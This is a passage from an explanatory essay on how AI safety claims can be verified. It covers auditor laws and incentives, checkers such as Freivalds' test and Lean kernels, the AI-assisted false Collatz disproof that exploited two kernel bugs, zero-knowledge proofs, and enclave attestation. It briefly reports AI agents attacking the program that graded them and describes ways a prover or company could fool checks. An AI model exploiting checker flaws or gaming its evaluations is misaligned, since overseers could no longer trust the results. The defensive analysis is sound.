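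California's governor signed a licensing law on 9 September 2026. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the framework as voluntary. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to set the criteria for approving verifiers and does not require developers to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is relevant but does not decide the case. Under an early version of the bill, shown in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless someone proved otherwise. Even a lenient certifier's certificate would then have helped a developer in court, so companies would have had more reason to look for a lenient certifier.

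An Illinois law of July 2026 requires large developers to hire an independent outside auditor every year to check their compliance. No other state had required this, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits begin on 1 January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and the penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones are small for a company that spends billions on a model.

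Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. A company is exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it relies on the company's own search.

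### One honest insider

An auditor has to ask for access, but an employee may have been present when the company decided what to conceal. WorldCom, an American telephone company that Andersen also audited, inflated its profits by recording ordinary costs as investments. In 2002, its head of internal audit, Cynthia Cooper, and her team uncovered $3.8 billion of these entries, which Andersen had missed.

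A false report stays credible only if everybody who could expose it keeps quiet. If *n* people know the truth and each has an independent probability *q* of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each person who knows a secret independently has a 2% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one of them does is about 10% with five people, 64% with 50, and 98% with 200. Adding witnesses therefore makes a secret harder to keep, whereas an extra accreditor in a chain of checkers is one more party to rely on.

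An insider also doesn't need a reputation for honesty, because the auditor can check a specific allegation, such as which file contains the 40 failures. The auditor still has to check, since the insider may be mistaken or hold a grudge, but looking at one file is much easier than searching a whole company.

The formula is too optimistic when employees have the same reason to stay silent. For example, they may all own shares in the company or fear for their careers in a small industry. The company can also restrict sensitive work to five people, and fewer may need to know as AI does more of the work. Employees' silence is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

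A warning also has to reach someone who will act on it. In August 2001, Sherron Watkins, a vice president at Enron, sent its chairman a letter warning about the company's accounting. Enron asked its own law firm to investigate, and the lawyers saw no need for a wider investigation. The public learned of her letter after the bankruptcy.

New laws give some protection to AI company staff who report risks. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) adds provisions to the state's labour code, the main ones covering employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) describes the law more broadly, as protecting people who disclose "significant health and safety risks" from frontier models. The covered employees can report a serious danger or a violation to the state attorney general, federal authorities or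 suitable people inside the company, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel. An engineer in another department who sees a doctored test result may have to rely on more general whistleblower laws.

The Illinois law also creates confidential reporting channels and protects employees who raise safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These duties begin on 1 January 2027, a year before the audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In Europe, the AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower rules to people who report violations of the act.

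A second California law of 2026 bars registered AI auditors from retaliating against their own employees for certain kinds of whistleblowing, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). This would help someone in Carl Bass's position. Brundage and colleagues would go further at level 4 by paying bounties to people who reveal stolen models or unaccounted-for computing power.

### Fees, careers and capture

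An old complaint about auditing is that the company pays the auditor. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN told Fathom that people will always doubt the impartiality of a "pay-for-play business". He would have accreditors make sure that auditors follow the rules, but the accreditors would need checking too unless they had better incentives than the auditors.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors' fees not to depend on the result, a rule that California has adopted for its verifiers. They admit this is not enough, because an auditor may still hope for next year's contract. At level 3, they therefore require the money to come from someone other than the company. They also called for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors. That year's laws and bills have mostly continued to let companies pay their own auditors. California lets verifiers charge the companies they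 assess, and the FRONTIER Act would let developers pay for their yearly compliance audits.

AI auditors would struggle to limit their dependence on any one client because the industry is so small. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor that served only AI developers would need at least seven clients of equal size to keep each below 15%. Brundage and colleagues name seven companies as examples when they compare safety policies. If these were the only developers, the auditor would need all seven as clients and would have no competitors. Working for other kinds of companies would help, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditing may need a higher limit.

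Experts who can audit AI companies are scarce, and many have worked for these companies or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit and would require waiting periods between working for an AI company and working as an auditor, in either order. Recent employees of AI companies could still do narrow technical work under someone else's direction. Brundage and colleagues also suggest training academics as auditors, which would enlarge the pool.

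An earlier version of California's AB 1405 banned auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The enacted law instead bans them from seeking or accepting such a job while they are taking part in the audit. It also has a general rule against conflicts of interest, but an auditor who hopes for an offer after the audit has much the same reason to be lenient as one who is already negotiating. The argument for the weaker rule is that a 12-month ban might keep good people out of auditing.

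AI companies, auditors, or a government that wants its national industry to look safe can capture the overseer too. Brundage and colleagues propose a board that has many members from outside both industries, draws funding from several sources, and lets several governments appoint and remove members. This would make capture harder, since someone would have to influence many parties at once. But governments that compete over AI may struggle to agree on the members.

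### Passing the audit with an unsafe model

An honest and competent audit can still check the wrong thing. Under the Illinois law, auditors confirm that companies comply with "their own standards", as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) puts it. A company that runs all ten of the easy tests it promised will pass, while one that runs 95 of the hundred hard tests it promised may fail, so the rule could encourage companies to promise less.

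Auditing a company against its own promises has some advantages. The company has to publish the promises, so critics can attack weak ones, and the audit shows whether the company kept them. Checking compliance is also more objective than judging safety, so it is harder for an auditor to disguise a favour to the company as a matter of opinion.

The FRONTIER Act would require every large developer to have a yearly audit of its compliance with its own framework. For the largest developers, a licensed organisation would also assess whether the framework and safeguards were adequate. Brundage and colleagues likewise want auditors to choose their own measures and tests instead of only confirming the company's.

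For the second kind of check, someone has to decide how safe a model must be. Under the bill's standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. One verifier might put the yearly chance of a disaster at one in a thousand and another at one in a million. An overseer could confirm that both had followed their approved methods and still not know which was right, because there is so little experience of such disasters.

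## Can a checker be made simple enough to trust?

An auditor who judges a model's safety needs expertise that few people have. Other claims take much less expertise to verify, because checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works without trusting whoever supplied the answer. If a check is simple enough, verifiers can do it themselves or read every line of the program that does it, which may end the chain of checkers.

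### Testing a product without multiplying

In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test for matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of the computing in a neural network. A matrix is a table of numbers. Suppose an untrusted machine multiplies two matrices A and B, each with n rows and n columns, and reports that the product is C. Repeating the work by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications. Freivalds' verifier does this instead:

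1. Toss a coin n times to make a list r of 0s and 1s.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Accept C only if the results of steps 2 and 3 are equal.

If C = AB, it always passes, because A(Br) = (AB)r = Cr. Multiplying an n × n matrix by a list of n numbers takes n² multiplications, and each round does this three times, for a total of about 3n².

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the machine outputs 51 instead of 50. If r is (1, 1), step 2 gives (41, 93) and step 3 gives (41, 94), so the check catches the error. If r is (1, 0), both steps give (19, 43) and the check misses the error, because the column that contains it is multiplied by 0.

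A wrong product of any size passes with probability at most 1/2. If C is wrong, the matrix D = AB − C has a non-zero entry in some column j. With every other coin toss in r held fixed, changing the j-th from 0 to 1 changes at least one entry of Dr, so Dr is non-zero for at least one of the two values, and the check catches the error. After twenty independent rounds, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, those rounds take about 6 billion multiplications, compared with a trillion for recomputing the product.

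The verifier relies on its own arithmetic and randomness, but not on the machine's honesty. If the machine can predict that r will be (1, 0), it can put anything in the second column of C, so it must hand over C before it learns r. The test also assumes exact arithmetic, but AI chips round their results, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences or require whole numbers. Finally, the test takes A and B as given. If A is supposed to contain a model's weights, the test can't show that it contains the right ones.

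Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh applied the test to neural networks in 2018. In their system, a shielded part of a processor sends the matrix multiplications to a fast, untrusted chip and checks the results.

### Questions the prover cannot predict

In the 1980s computer scientists developed a more general method, the *interactive proof*, in which a verifier with little computing power asks a much more powerful prover unpredictable questions. The verifier can even check a claim about something it cannot perceive. Suppose a colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him, and a friend claims they are different colours. He puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If she can see the colours, she will always be right. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess, and her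 chance of being right twenty times in a row would be less than one in a million.

The *sum-check protocol*, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised around 1990, does something similar for long calculations. For example, a prover might be asked to add up the values of g(x, y) = x + 2xy for every combination of x and y where each is 0 or 1. The true total is 4, but the prover claims 5.

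1. The verifier asks for the total as a formula in x, with only y added up. The honest answer is 4x. Its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 4, which would contradict the claim, so the prover sends 5x.
2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 7. The prover now has to defend the claim that g(7, 0) + g(7, 1) is 35, when it is really 28.
3. The verifier asks for g(7, y) as a formula in y. The honest answer, 7 + 14y, gives 28, so the prover lies again and sends 7 + 21y, which gives 35.
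4. The verifier picks a random y, say 3. The prover's formula gives 70. The verifier works out g(7, 3) itself, gets 49, and rejects the claim.

Each lie forces the prover to tell another, until it has lied about something the verifier can calculate. The lie goes undetected only if one of the verifier's random numbers gives the same value in the false formula as in the true one. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if the verifier picks from a million numbers, the chance of this is at most one in a million each time. With 40 variables instead of two, the sum has about a trillion terms, but the verifier still needs only 40 short formulas and one calculation of its own.

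Adi Shamir extended this result to every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. But the prover may need an impossible amount of time to produce the answers. Researchers have drawn on this theory in proposing that AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge.

### Reading the source code is not enough

A checker of this kind may be a page of source code, but a compiler has to translate that code into the binary instructions that the computer executes. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed what a compromised compiler can do.

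Thompson modified a compiler to recognise two programs. When it compiled the Unix login program, it secretly added a password of his choosing. When it compiled the *compiler*, it added both tricks to the new copy. Thompson could then delete the tricks from the compiler's source code, so anyone reading the source of either program would find nothing wrong. Recompiling the compiler from its clean source would still produce a rigged one, because the rigged compiler did the compiling. Thompson's moral was "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that someone could hide the same kind of trick lower down, even in the instructions built into a processor.

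David A. Wheeler published a reply in 2005 and developed it in his doctoral dissertation of 2009. His method, *diverse double-compiling*, uses a second compiler to test the first:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler.
2. Use the resulting program to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the output, bit by bit, with the suspect compiler.

The program from step 1 will look different from the suspect because the second compiler translates code differently. But it should behave like an unrigged version of the suspect, since it comes from the same source code. When it compiles that source code in step 2, it should produce an exact copy of the unrigged suspect. If the suspect is rigged, it contains instructions that the copy lacks. Wheeler tested the method on several compilers, including the widely used GCC and a deliberately rigged Lisp compiler, and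 it exposed the rigged one.

The second compiler can be old, slow, or even rigged in some other way, as long as nothing in it interferes with compiling this source code. This assumes much less than trusting the suspect compiler would. The assumption fails if one attacker has rigged both compilers to match, so the verifier should pick a second compiler that the attacker is unlikely to have reached. The same input must also always compile to the same output. A match proves only that the binary corresponds to the source code, so someone still has to read the source.

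### The false disproof of July 2026

Mathematicians have built the best-known simple checkers. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) explains that software has checked every step of a formal proof, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean, a popular program for writing such proofs, is large and complicated. But a small part of it, the *kernel*, has to approve every proof, so a mistake elsewhere in Lean should not let a false theorem pass.

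According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), nobody reported a soundness bug (a fault that lets false statements pass) in the kernel of Lean 3 during its release history. Then, on 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof was false, but Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey had written in a different programming language.

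In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) attribute nanoda's failure to "shared architectural blind spots". Their source is computer scientist Lawrence Paulson's Machine Logic post *Why is it all in the kernel?*, which opens by saying only that nanoda "somehow" missed the error too.

Lean's own records point to two separate flaws, one in the official kernel and one in nanoda. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), traces the official kernel's failure to *nested types*, data types defined in terms of themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. The kernel dropped some parameters of these definitions before checking them. Nanoda did check those parameters, but it failed to check a name in expressions that pick a component out of a structure. The disproof was built to put something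 nanoda wrongly accepted in the part the official kernel never checked. The release notes for the repair, Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), also state that nanoda did not have the official kernel's bug.

Nanoda's maintainers had fixed its flaw a week before anyone reported Lean's, so the false proof passed only an outdated version of nanoda. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

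*Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections*, by the security company VulnCheck, lists two missing checks in the official kernel, one of which resembles nanoda's flaw. The two kernels may therefore also have had a similar weakness. But nanoda checked the nested types, so DeMillo and Lipton are wrong to treat the episode as one blind spot that both kernels shared.

They would have had a better example in lean4lean, a third kernel, which did share the flaw in nested types because its author had carried over that part of the official design. A bug from the following month is another. In August, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find three more ways to make the official kernel accept a contradiction. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) records how the other checkers fared:

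| Flaw in the official kernel | Did nanoda accept the bad proof? | Other checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parameters in nested types (the Collatz case) | An outdated version did, through a flaw of its own | lean4lean had the same flaw |
| Stored comparisons that made an answer depend on earlier questions | No | A new checker also caught it |
| A faulty test for whether something is a proposition | Yes | lean4lean probably unaffected |
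| A counter that overflowed and corrupted the memory | No | Safe unless built on Lean's own runtime software |

Four cases are too few to estimate a reliable rate, but they suggest that a second kernel catches many of the first one's errors and misses some.

The Collatz case also shows a limit to using independent checkers. If two checkers make unrelated mistakes at random, a false proof will rarely pass both, and multiplying their error rates gives the chance that it does. A deceptive prover, though, can look for one flaw in each checker and write a single proof that exploits both. Having two independent checkers makes this harder, but the prover's chance of success depends on how well it can search for flaws, and AI models have become very good at finding bugs.

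### What the quick repair shows

De Moura's team published a fix on 28 July, one hour after receiving the report. The quick response reflects well on the maintainers, but it is weak evidence about the remaining code, as the discoveries in August confirmed. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists another soundness bug, besides the Collatz one, that could get past Lean's recommended procedure for checking strangers' proofs unless people also used an outside checker.

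The claim that no input makes the kernel accept a falsehood has the same logical form, Π₁, as the claim that no question makes a model misbehave. One counterexample refutes such a claim, but removing it doesn't prove that there are no others. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) lists three ways to gain confidence in a kernel: rechecking its results with an independent verifier, proving it correct in a further theory, or keeping it small enough to inspect.

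The fame of the Collatz conjecture probably also helped people notice the error, since a disproof was bound to attract attention. A false lemma in an obscure field might have gone unnoticed for longer. But anyone can rerun a formal proof file through a corrected kernel, so fixing the kernel can expose old mistakes as well as prevent new ones.

Ordinary Lean code also couldn't trigger the flaw, because another part of Lean checked the missing parameters first. Triggering it required sending a specially built definition directly to the kernel. This was unlikely to affect a mathematician checking her own work, but it was a risk for anyone checking a proof from an untrusted AI system. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked to. That may change, since *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability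 Is $\Sigma_1$* reports that AI agents in a July evaluation attacked the program that graded them before they attacked anything else.

The trusted base can also grow without any fault in the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bogus proof that exploited a disagreement between two parts of Lean. For a one-character piece of text at an extremely distant position, Lean's logical definition gave an empty piece, while the compiled code returned the whole text. The bogus proof used a command that lets a proof rely on compiled code, combined the two answers into a contradiction, and derived Fermat's theorem from it. Lean listed this reliance as an extra axiom, so a careful reader could have rejected the proof. A reader who looked only for the blue tick would have faced Thompson's problem, because they would have been trusting the compiler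 without checking it.

### The case for several kernels

De Moura concludes that independent kernels still work, because the false disproof needed two distinct bugs, but that people must keep both kernels up to date. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that his team has included four additional kernels with Lean since October, and that one command runs a proof through all of them. Two are nanoda and lean4lean. The other two address errors that an extra kernel written in the usual way might repeat.

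Con-leche is a kernel that has been proved consistent. Anthropic's Claude models wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, which rules out contradictions as long as the set theory is consistent. Programming mistakes in the kernel are therefore excluded as a source of false theorems. By Gödel's theorem, Lean could not have proved con-leche consistent without an outside assumption of this kind.

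The official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so some circularity remains. In principle, a bug in the official kernel could have made it accept an invalid proof. This is less troubling than a kernel that is the only check on itself, because anyone can examine the proof and rerun it with other checkers. Con-leche also depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, which the proof does not cover.

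The fourth kernel, con-ron, is meant to address that gap. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used a verification tool to prove that the translation follows the same checking method. De Moura thinks it very unlikely that the Rust compiler has the same bug as Lean's. Like Wheeler's method, this builds confidence by sending the same design through two unrelated compilers. It doesn't protect against a mistake in the design itself, so that protection has to come from con-leche's consistency proof.

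With eight threads, con-leche checks Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in only about 100 seconds. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians used con-leche to check it. By early December, according to Breitner, a public testing site included 36 Lean checkers.

### DeMillo and Lipton's wider objection

DeMillo, Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that people come to believe a theorem through a social process in which mathematicians read it, criticise it and use it. DeMillo and Lipton returned to the argument after OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematical papers in October 2026, which claimed full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. They argue that to accept the machine-checked papers, a mathematician must trust the AI model's reasoning, the translation into Lean, the compiler and the engineers who wrote the kernel. They conclude,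 citing Thompson, that automation has hidden the need for trust without removing it.

The list of what must be trusted should not include the reasoning of the model that found a formal proof, because a sound kernel will reject the proof if it is wrong. Freivalds' algorithm likewise checks a matrix product without relying on the machine that computed it. The kernel and the software beneath it must still be trusted, and the summer's bugs show that this is a real weakness.

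DeMillo and Lipton also treat OpenAI's withdrawal of some papers as evidence that the automated process is fragile. But Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that the three papers retracted by mid-November because of a sign error had no Lean code. Their retraction is therefore not evidence against the kernel, but it suggests that both human readers and formal checkers should check such papers.

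Their fear of a collapse is better founded, because later proofs build on earlier ones, and a single false result in a shared library would let someone prove anything. Frequent rechecking with different kernels reduces the danger, though it can't rule out a flaw they all share.

Human readers are fallible too. Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, in 1998. After years of work, the referees reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not vouch for all of it. The social process of checking the proof fell short because the referees ran out of attention, which DeMillo and Lipton rightly call scarce. Hales then led a project to check the proof formally, which finished in 2014.

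Their case is stronger on the question of what a proof proves. Euler's formula states that the number of corners of a solid, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, is 2. This is true of a cube, but a picture frame gives 0 and a cube with a hollow inside gives 4. Mathematicians took another century to define the solids for which the formula holds. A kernel would have accepted a correct proof for whichever definition it was given.

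In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give examples of AI systems changing the meaning of mathematics when translating it into Lean. One is OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. They show that the Lean version does not correspond to the written argument. Despite this mismatch, a valid Lean proof still establishes the theorem if the *statement* is translated faithfully, but it provides no evidence that the written argument is correct. They also prove that removing the ambiguities from ordinary mathematical writing is, informally speaking, harder than any computational problem, so no general program can guarantee faithful translation.

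DeMillo and Lipton's last complaint is that a machine's verdict is a single bit, verified or not, from which nobody learns anything. That matters a great deal to mathematicians, but one bit might be enough for a hospital group choosing an AI model, if the verification covered what the group needed to know.

### Proving which model gave an answer

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces the verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The game with the coloured balls is an example, since the colour-blind man learns that the balls differ but not which one is red. An AI company could use such a proof to show that an answer came from a particular model, without handing over the weights:

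1. The company publishes a *commitment* to the weights, a short string that pins them down without revealing them.
2. Someone asks a question, and the company runs the model and gives the answer.
3. The company expresses the run as a long series of equations and proves, often with a version of the sum-check protocol, that the committed weights satisfy them for this question and this answer.
4. The verifier checks the proof on an ordinary computer.

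The proof shows that running the committed weights on this question according to these equations gives this answer. The equations generally use whole numbers, so they describe a rounded version of the model, which may occasionally answer differently from the version customers use.

Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that they could prove a complete run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. An AI chip can run a model of that size over a page of text in about a second, so proving the run takes hundreds of times as long as the run. In 2025 Wenjie Qu and colleagues reported that their system, zkGPT, needed less than 25 seconds to prove a run of GPT-2, a far smaller model from 2019.

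That is far too slow for every conversation with a popular chatbot, but it might be fast enough for a safety test. If each of the thousand trials in the hospital example needed one 15-minute proof, the test would take 250 hours on one chip and cost about $500 at a rental price of $2 an hour. If costs rose in proportion to model size, which may be optimistic, the same test on a model with a trillion parameters would cost about $38,000. An outside audit costs several times as much. Hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the software it runs, is much cheaper but adds the chip and its maker to the trusted base.

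Such proofs would remove some items from the hospital group's trusted base. The company could no longer invent answers or test one model and deliver another, provided that it also proved a sample of the answers it gave customers. It could also prove that a program had counted the refusals correctly. But it could still have trained the model on the test questions. And if the model's answers involve chance and nobody fixes the random numbers in advance, it could still run the test 27 times and show only the best result.

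The randomness inside the proof also needs care. To avoid a long exchange of messages, the prover usually computes the verifier's "random" questions itself by applying a scrambling function to its own earlier messages. In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that, for one well-known type of proof, a dishonest prover can design a computation for which it can prove a false result. The prover in effect knows in advance what the verifier will check, which Freivalds' test has to prevent.

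Cryptographic assumptions belong to the trusted base, including the assumption that nobody can find two sets of weights that match the same commitment. In their December 2026 *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the two companies announced that their models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name the algorithms.

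Even with perfect cryptography, a proof about a thousand answers covers only those answers. A formal proof can in principle cover every possible input. Suppose someone proves that no input makes a certain program open a network connection. If that were false, some input would make the program open one, and a finite calculation could confirm it. The axioms would then prove both the theorem and its negation. So the theorem is true as long as the axioms are consistent, as *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* points out for safety claims of this form.

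Unlike "opens a network connection", the property "gives usable help with making a dangerous virus" has no exact definition. Whether an answer helps depends on what the reader already knows and can do, and experts may disagree. A developer could prove a substitute property, such as that a filter blocks every answer containing a phrase on a list. Even if the kernel checked that proof without error, the model could still explain the same procedure in other words.

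## What do trusted execution environments prove, and what must still be trusted?

Cryptographic proofs of a model's answers are slow to produce. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE), also called a secure enclave, can provide similar evidence at close to normal speed. It is a part of a chip that runs programs and stores data where the machine's owner and operator can't reach them, and the chip can sign a statement about the software inside. But the verifier has to trust the chip and its manufacturer.

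Trask and colleagues describe how a computer's operator can cheat its users by reading their data or by pretending to run one program while running another. Enclaves are meant to prevent both. The second kind of cheating would let a company run a safety test on a safer model than the one it sells.

### How attestation works

The signed statement is called an *attestation*. Suppose the hospital group wants to know that a particular testing program is running in a distant data centre. The process has six steps:

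1. The chip maker burns secret numbers into the chip during manufacture. From these the chip derives a private key for signing, and a public key with which anyone can check its signatures.
2. The maker publishes a certificate for the public key, which shows that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
3. When the enclave starts, each layer of software takes a fingerprint of the next layer before handing over control, from the firmware up to the testing program. The fingerprint, or *measurement*, is a hash, a short number that changes completely if anyone alters one character of the software.
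4. The hospital group sends a random number that it has never used before.
5. The chip signs a report containing the measurements, the random number and a public key that the enclave has just created.
6. The group checks the signature against the maker's certificate, looks for its own random number, and compares the measurements with the values it expects. If everything matches, it encrypts its data with the enclave's new key and sends it.

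The random number prevents the operator from replaying an old report, and the enclave's new key prevents the operator from showing the group a genuine report from one machine and receiving the data on another.

Many systems combine the measurements into a single running value. If the current value is *m*, loading software *x* replaces it with H(m, H(x)), where H is the hash function. Software can update the value this way but can't restore an earlier one, so a malicious program that loads early can't later erase the evidence that it loaded.

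Large AI models run mostly on graphics chips. In the setup described in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the verifier needs one report from an Intel processor and another from an Nvidia graphics chip, and so depends on two chip makers. The link between the two chips is encrypted, and the graphics chip releases its keys only after the attestation succeeds. The security study *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes Nvidia's system as proprietary, complex and lacking public specifications, which makes it hard for outsiders to examine.

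The lowest layers of software in the processor are also closed, so nobody outside the chip maker can rebuild them. Trask and colleagues point out that these layers are the same for every customer, so an operator can't alter them to target one victim. The chip also ties the version number of this software to its signing key, so a machine can't pass off an old version as a new one. These limits on the operator are useful, but they don't apply to the chip maker, and a fault at this level would affect every enclave of the same kind at once.

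### What a fingerprint leaves out

A matching measurement shows that the enclave loaded the expected software, but not what the software does. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) traces this objection to a 2004 paper by Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi and Christian Stüble. Suppose an AI company supplies a secret testing program and also tells the hospital group which measurement to expect. The measurements will match even if the program records a refusal no matter what the model answers.

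If the source code is public, *reproducible builds* can close this gap. Two people who compile the same source code may get slightly different programs, for example because the compiler inserts the date. A reproducible build removes such differences, so anyone can compile the source, obtain an identical program and calculate its measurement. The hospital group can leave this to others because, as Trask and colleagues explain, one honest person who rebuilds the software and publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution. Somebody still has to read the source code, and the compiler remains in the trusted base.

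Cloud companies have only partly opened their systems to this kind of check. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a survey by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that Google publishes the firmware for its confidential machines as a compiled program, without the source code. Microsoft has published the source code of the equivalent layer, but outsiders can't confirm that the machines run that code.

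A second gap is that an enclave may use data that nobody measured. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit of a system that uses AI to summarise WhatsApp messages inside enclaves, so that the service's owner, Meta, can't read them. Before the launch, the auditors found 28 problems, eight of them of high severity. Several would have let an attacker get past a valid attestation:

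- The enclave loaded some settings after taking its measurements. A malicious insider could have used them to add code that copied every message.
- The measurements left out the tables that describe the machine's hardware to the operating system. False tables could have opened the protected memory to an attacker.
- The system accepted the firmware's own report of which security updates it had, instead of checking the chip maker's certificate.
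- The report contained no fresh random number, so an attacker who broke into one enclave once could have reused its report indefinitely.

Meta fixed 16 of the problems completely and four partly, and explained why it left the other eight, all minor, unfixed. The audit found no basic flaw in the idea of an enclave. But a user who checked the attestation correctly would have had no warning of these problems, and it took skilled human auditors to find them.

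Measurements taken at start-up also don't cover later changes. An administrator who can log in to the enclave can change the program after the chip has signed the report. Trask and colleagues therefore require an operating system without remote login. They also speculate that if an AI model under test tampered with its surroundings, the measurement would stop matching and the machine would halt immediately. That would require continuous measurement and a mechanism that halts the machine when it detects a mismatch.

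### Testing a model inside an enclave

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a safety test for a company and an auditor who don't trust each other. The company won't reveal its model's weights, and the auditor won't reveal its questions. The design has three steps:

1. If the model is too large for the enclave, the company compresses it inside one. The attestation links the hash of the compressed version to the hash of the original.
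2. The company and the auditor each send their secrets, encrypted, to a new enclave. It runs the test and publishes an attestation that links the hashes of the model, the questions and the test program to the score.
3. When customers use the model, it runs in another enclave, which checks that the weights have the hash recorded in the test. Customers receive an attestation with each answer.

The third step deals with a company that has one model tested and sells another. A customer can also keep the attestation of a bad answer and later show a regulator that the answer came from the audited model.

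Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with a compressed version of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They ran 500 prompts from each of three standard benchmarks. The model answered 51.4% of the general-knowledge questions correctly in the enclave, and 52.6% and 48.6% in two runs on ordinary processors, so the enclave made no clear difference. The uncompressed model scored 58.9% on a graphics chip. The compressed model gave toxic answers 2.4% of the time in the enclave, compared with 2.6% for the uncompressed model.

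Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap in accuracy to compression and a shorter context. The gap is a reason for caution about the first step, because an attestation can show that one model is a compressed version of another but not that the two behave alike. A compressed model might refuse a dangerous request that the full model would answer, or answer one that the full model would refuse.

The prototype was slow because Nitro Enclaves couldn't use graphics chips. It produced 1.84 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip. A hundred thousand tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary processor and $0.12 on the graphics chip, so the enclave was about 48 times as expensive as the graphics chip. The overhead of 21.7 times that Schnabl and colleagues report compares the ordinary processor, not the enclave, with the graphics chip.

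A single test would still be affordable. If each of the thousand trials in the hospital example needed 500 tokens, the test would take about 75 hours and cost $29 in the prototype, compared with 41 minutes and 60 cents on a graphics chip without an enclave. By the earlier estimate, cryptographic proofs of a thousand runs of a somewhat larger model would cost about $500.

The prototype relied heavily on Amazon, which made the Nitro enclave technology, ran the data centre and signed the attestations. Schnabl and colleagues also rely on encrypted memory to keep out physical attackers, but according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Nitro doesn't encrypt memory and offers no protection against an Amazon insider with access to the machine.

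### The Gemini pilot

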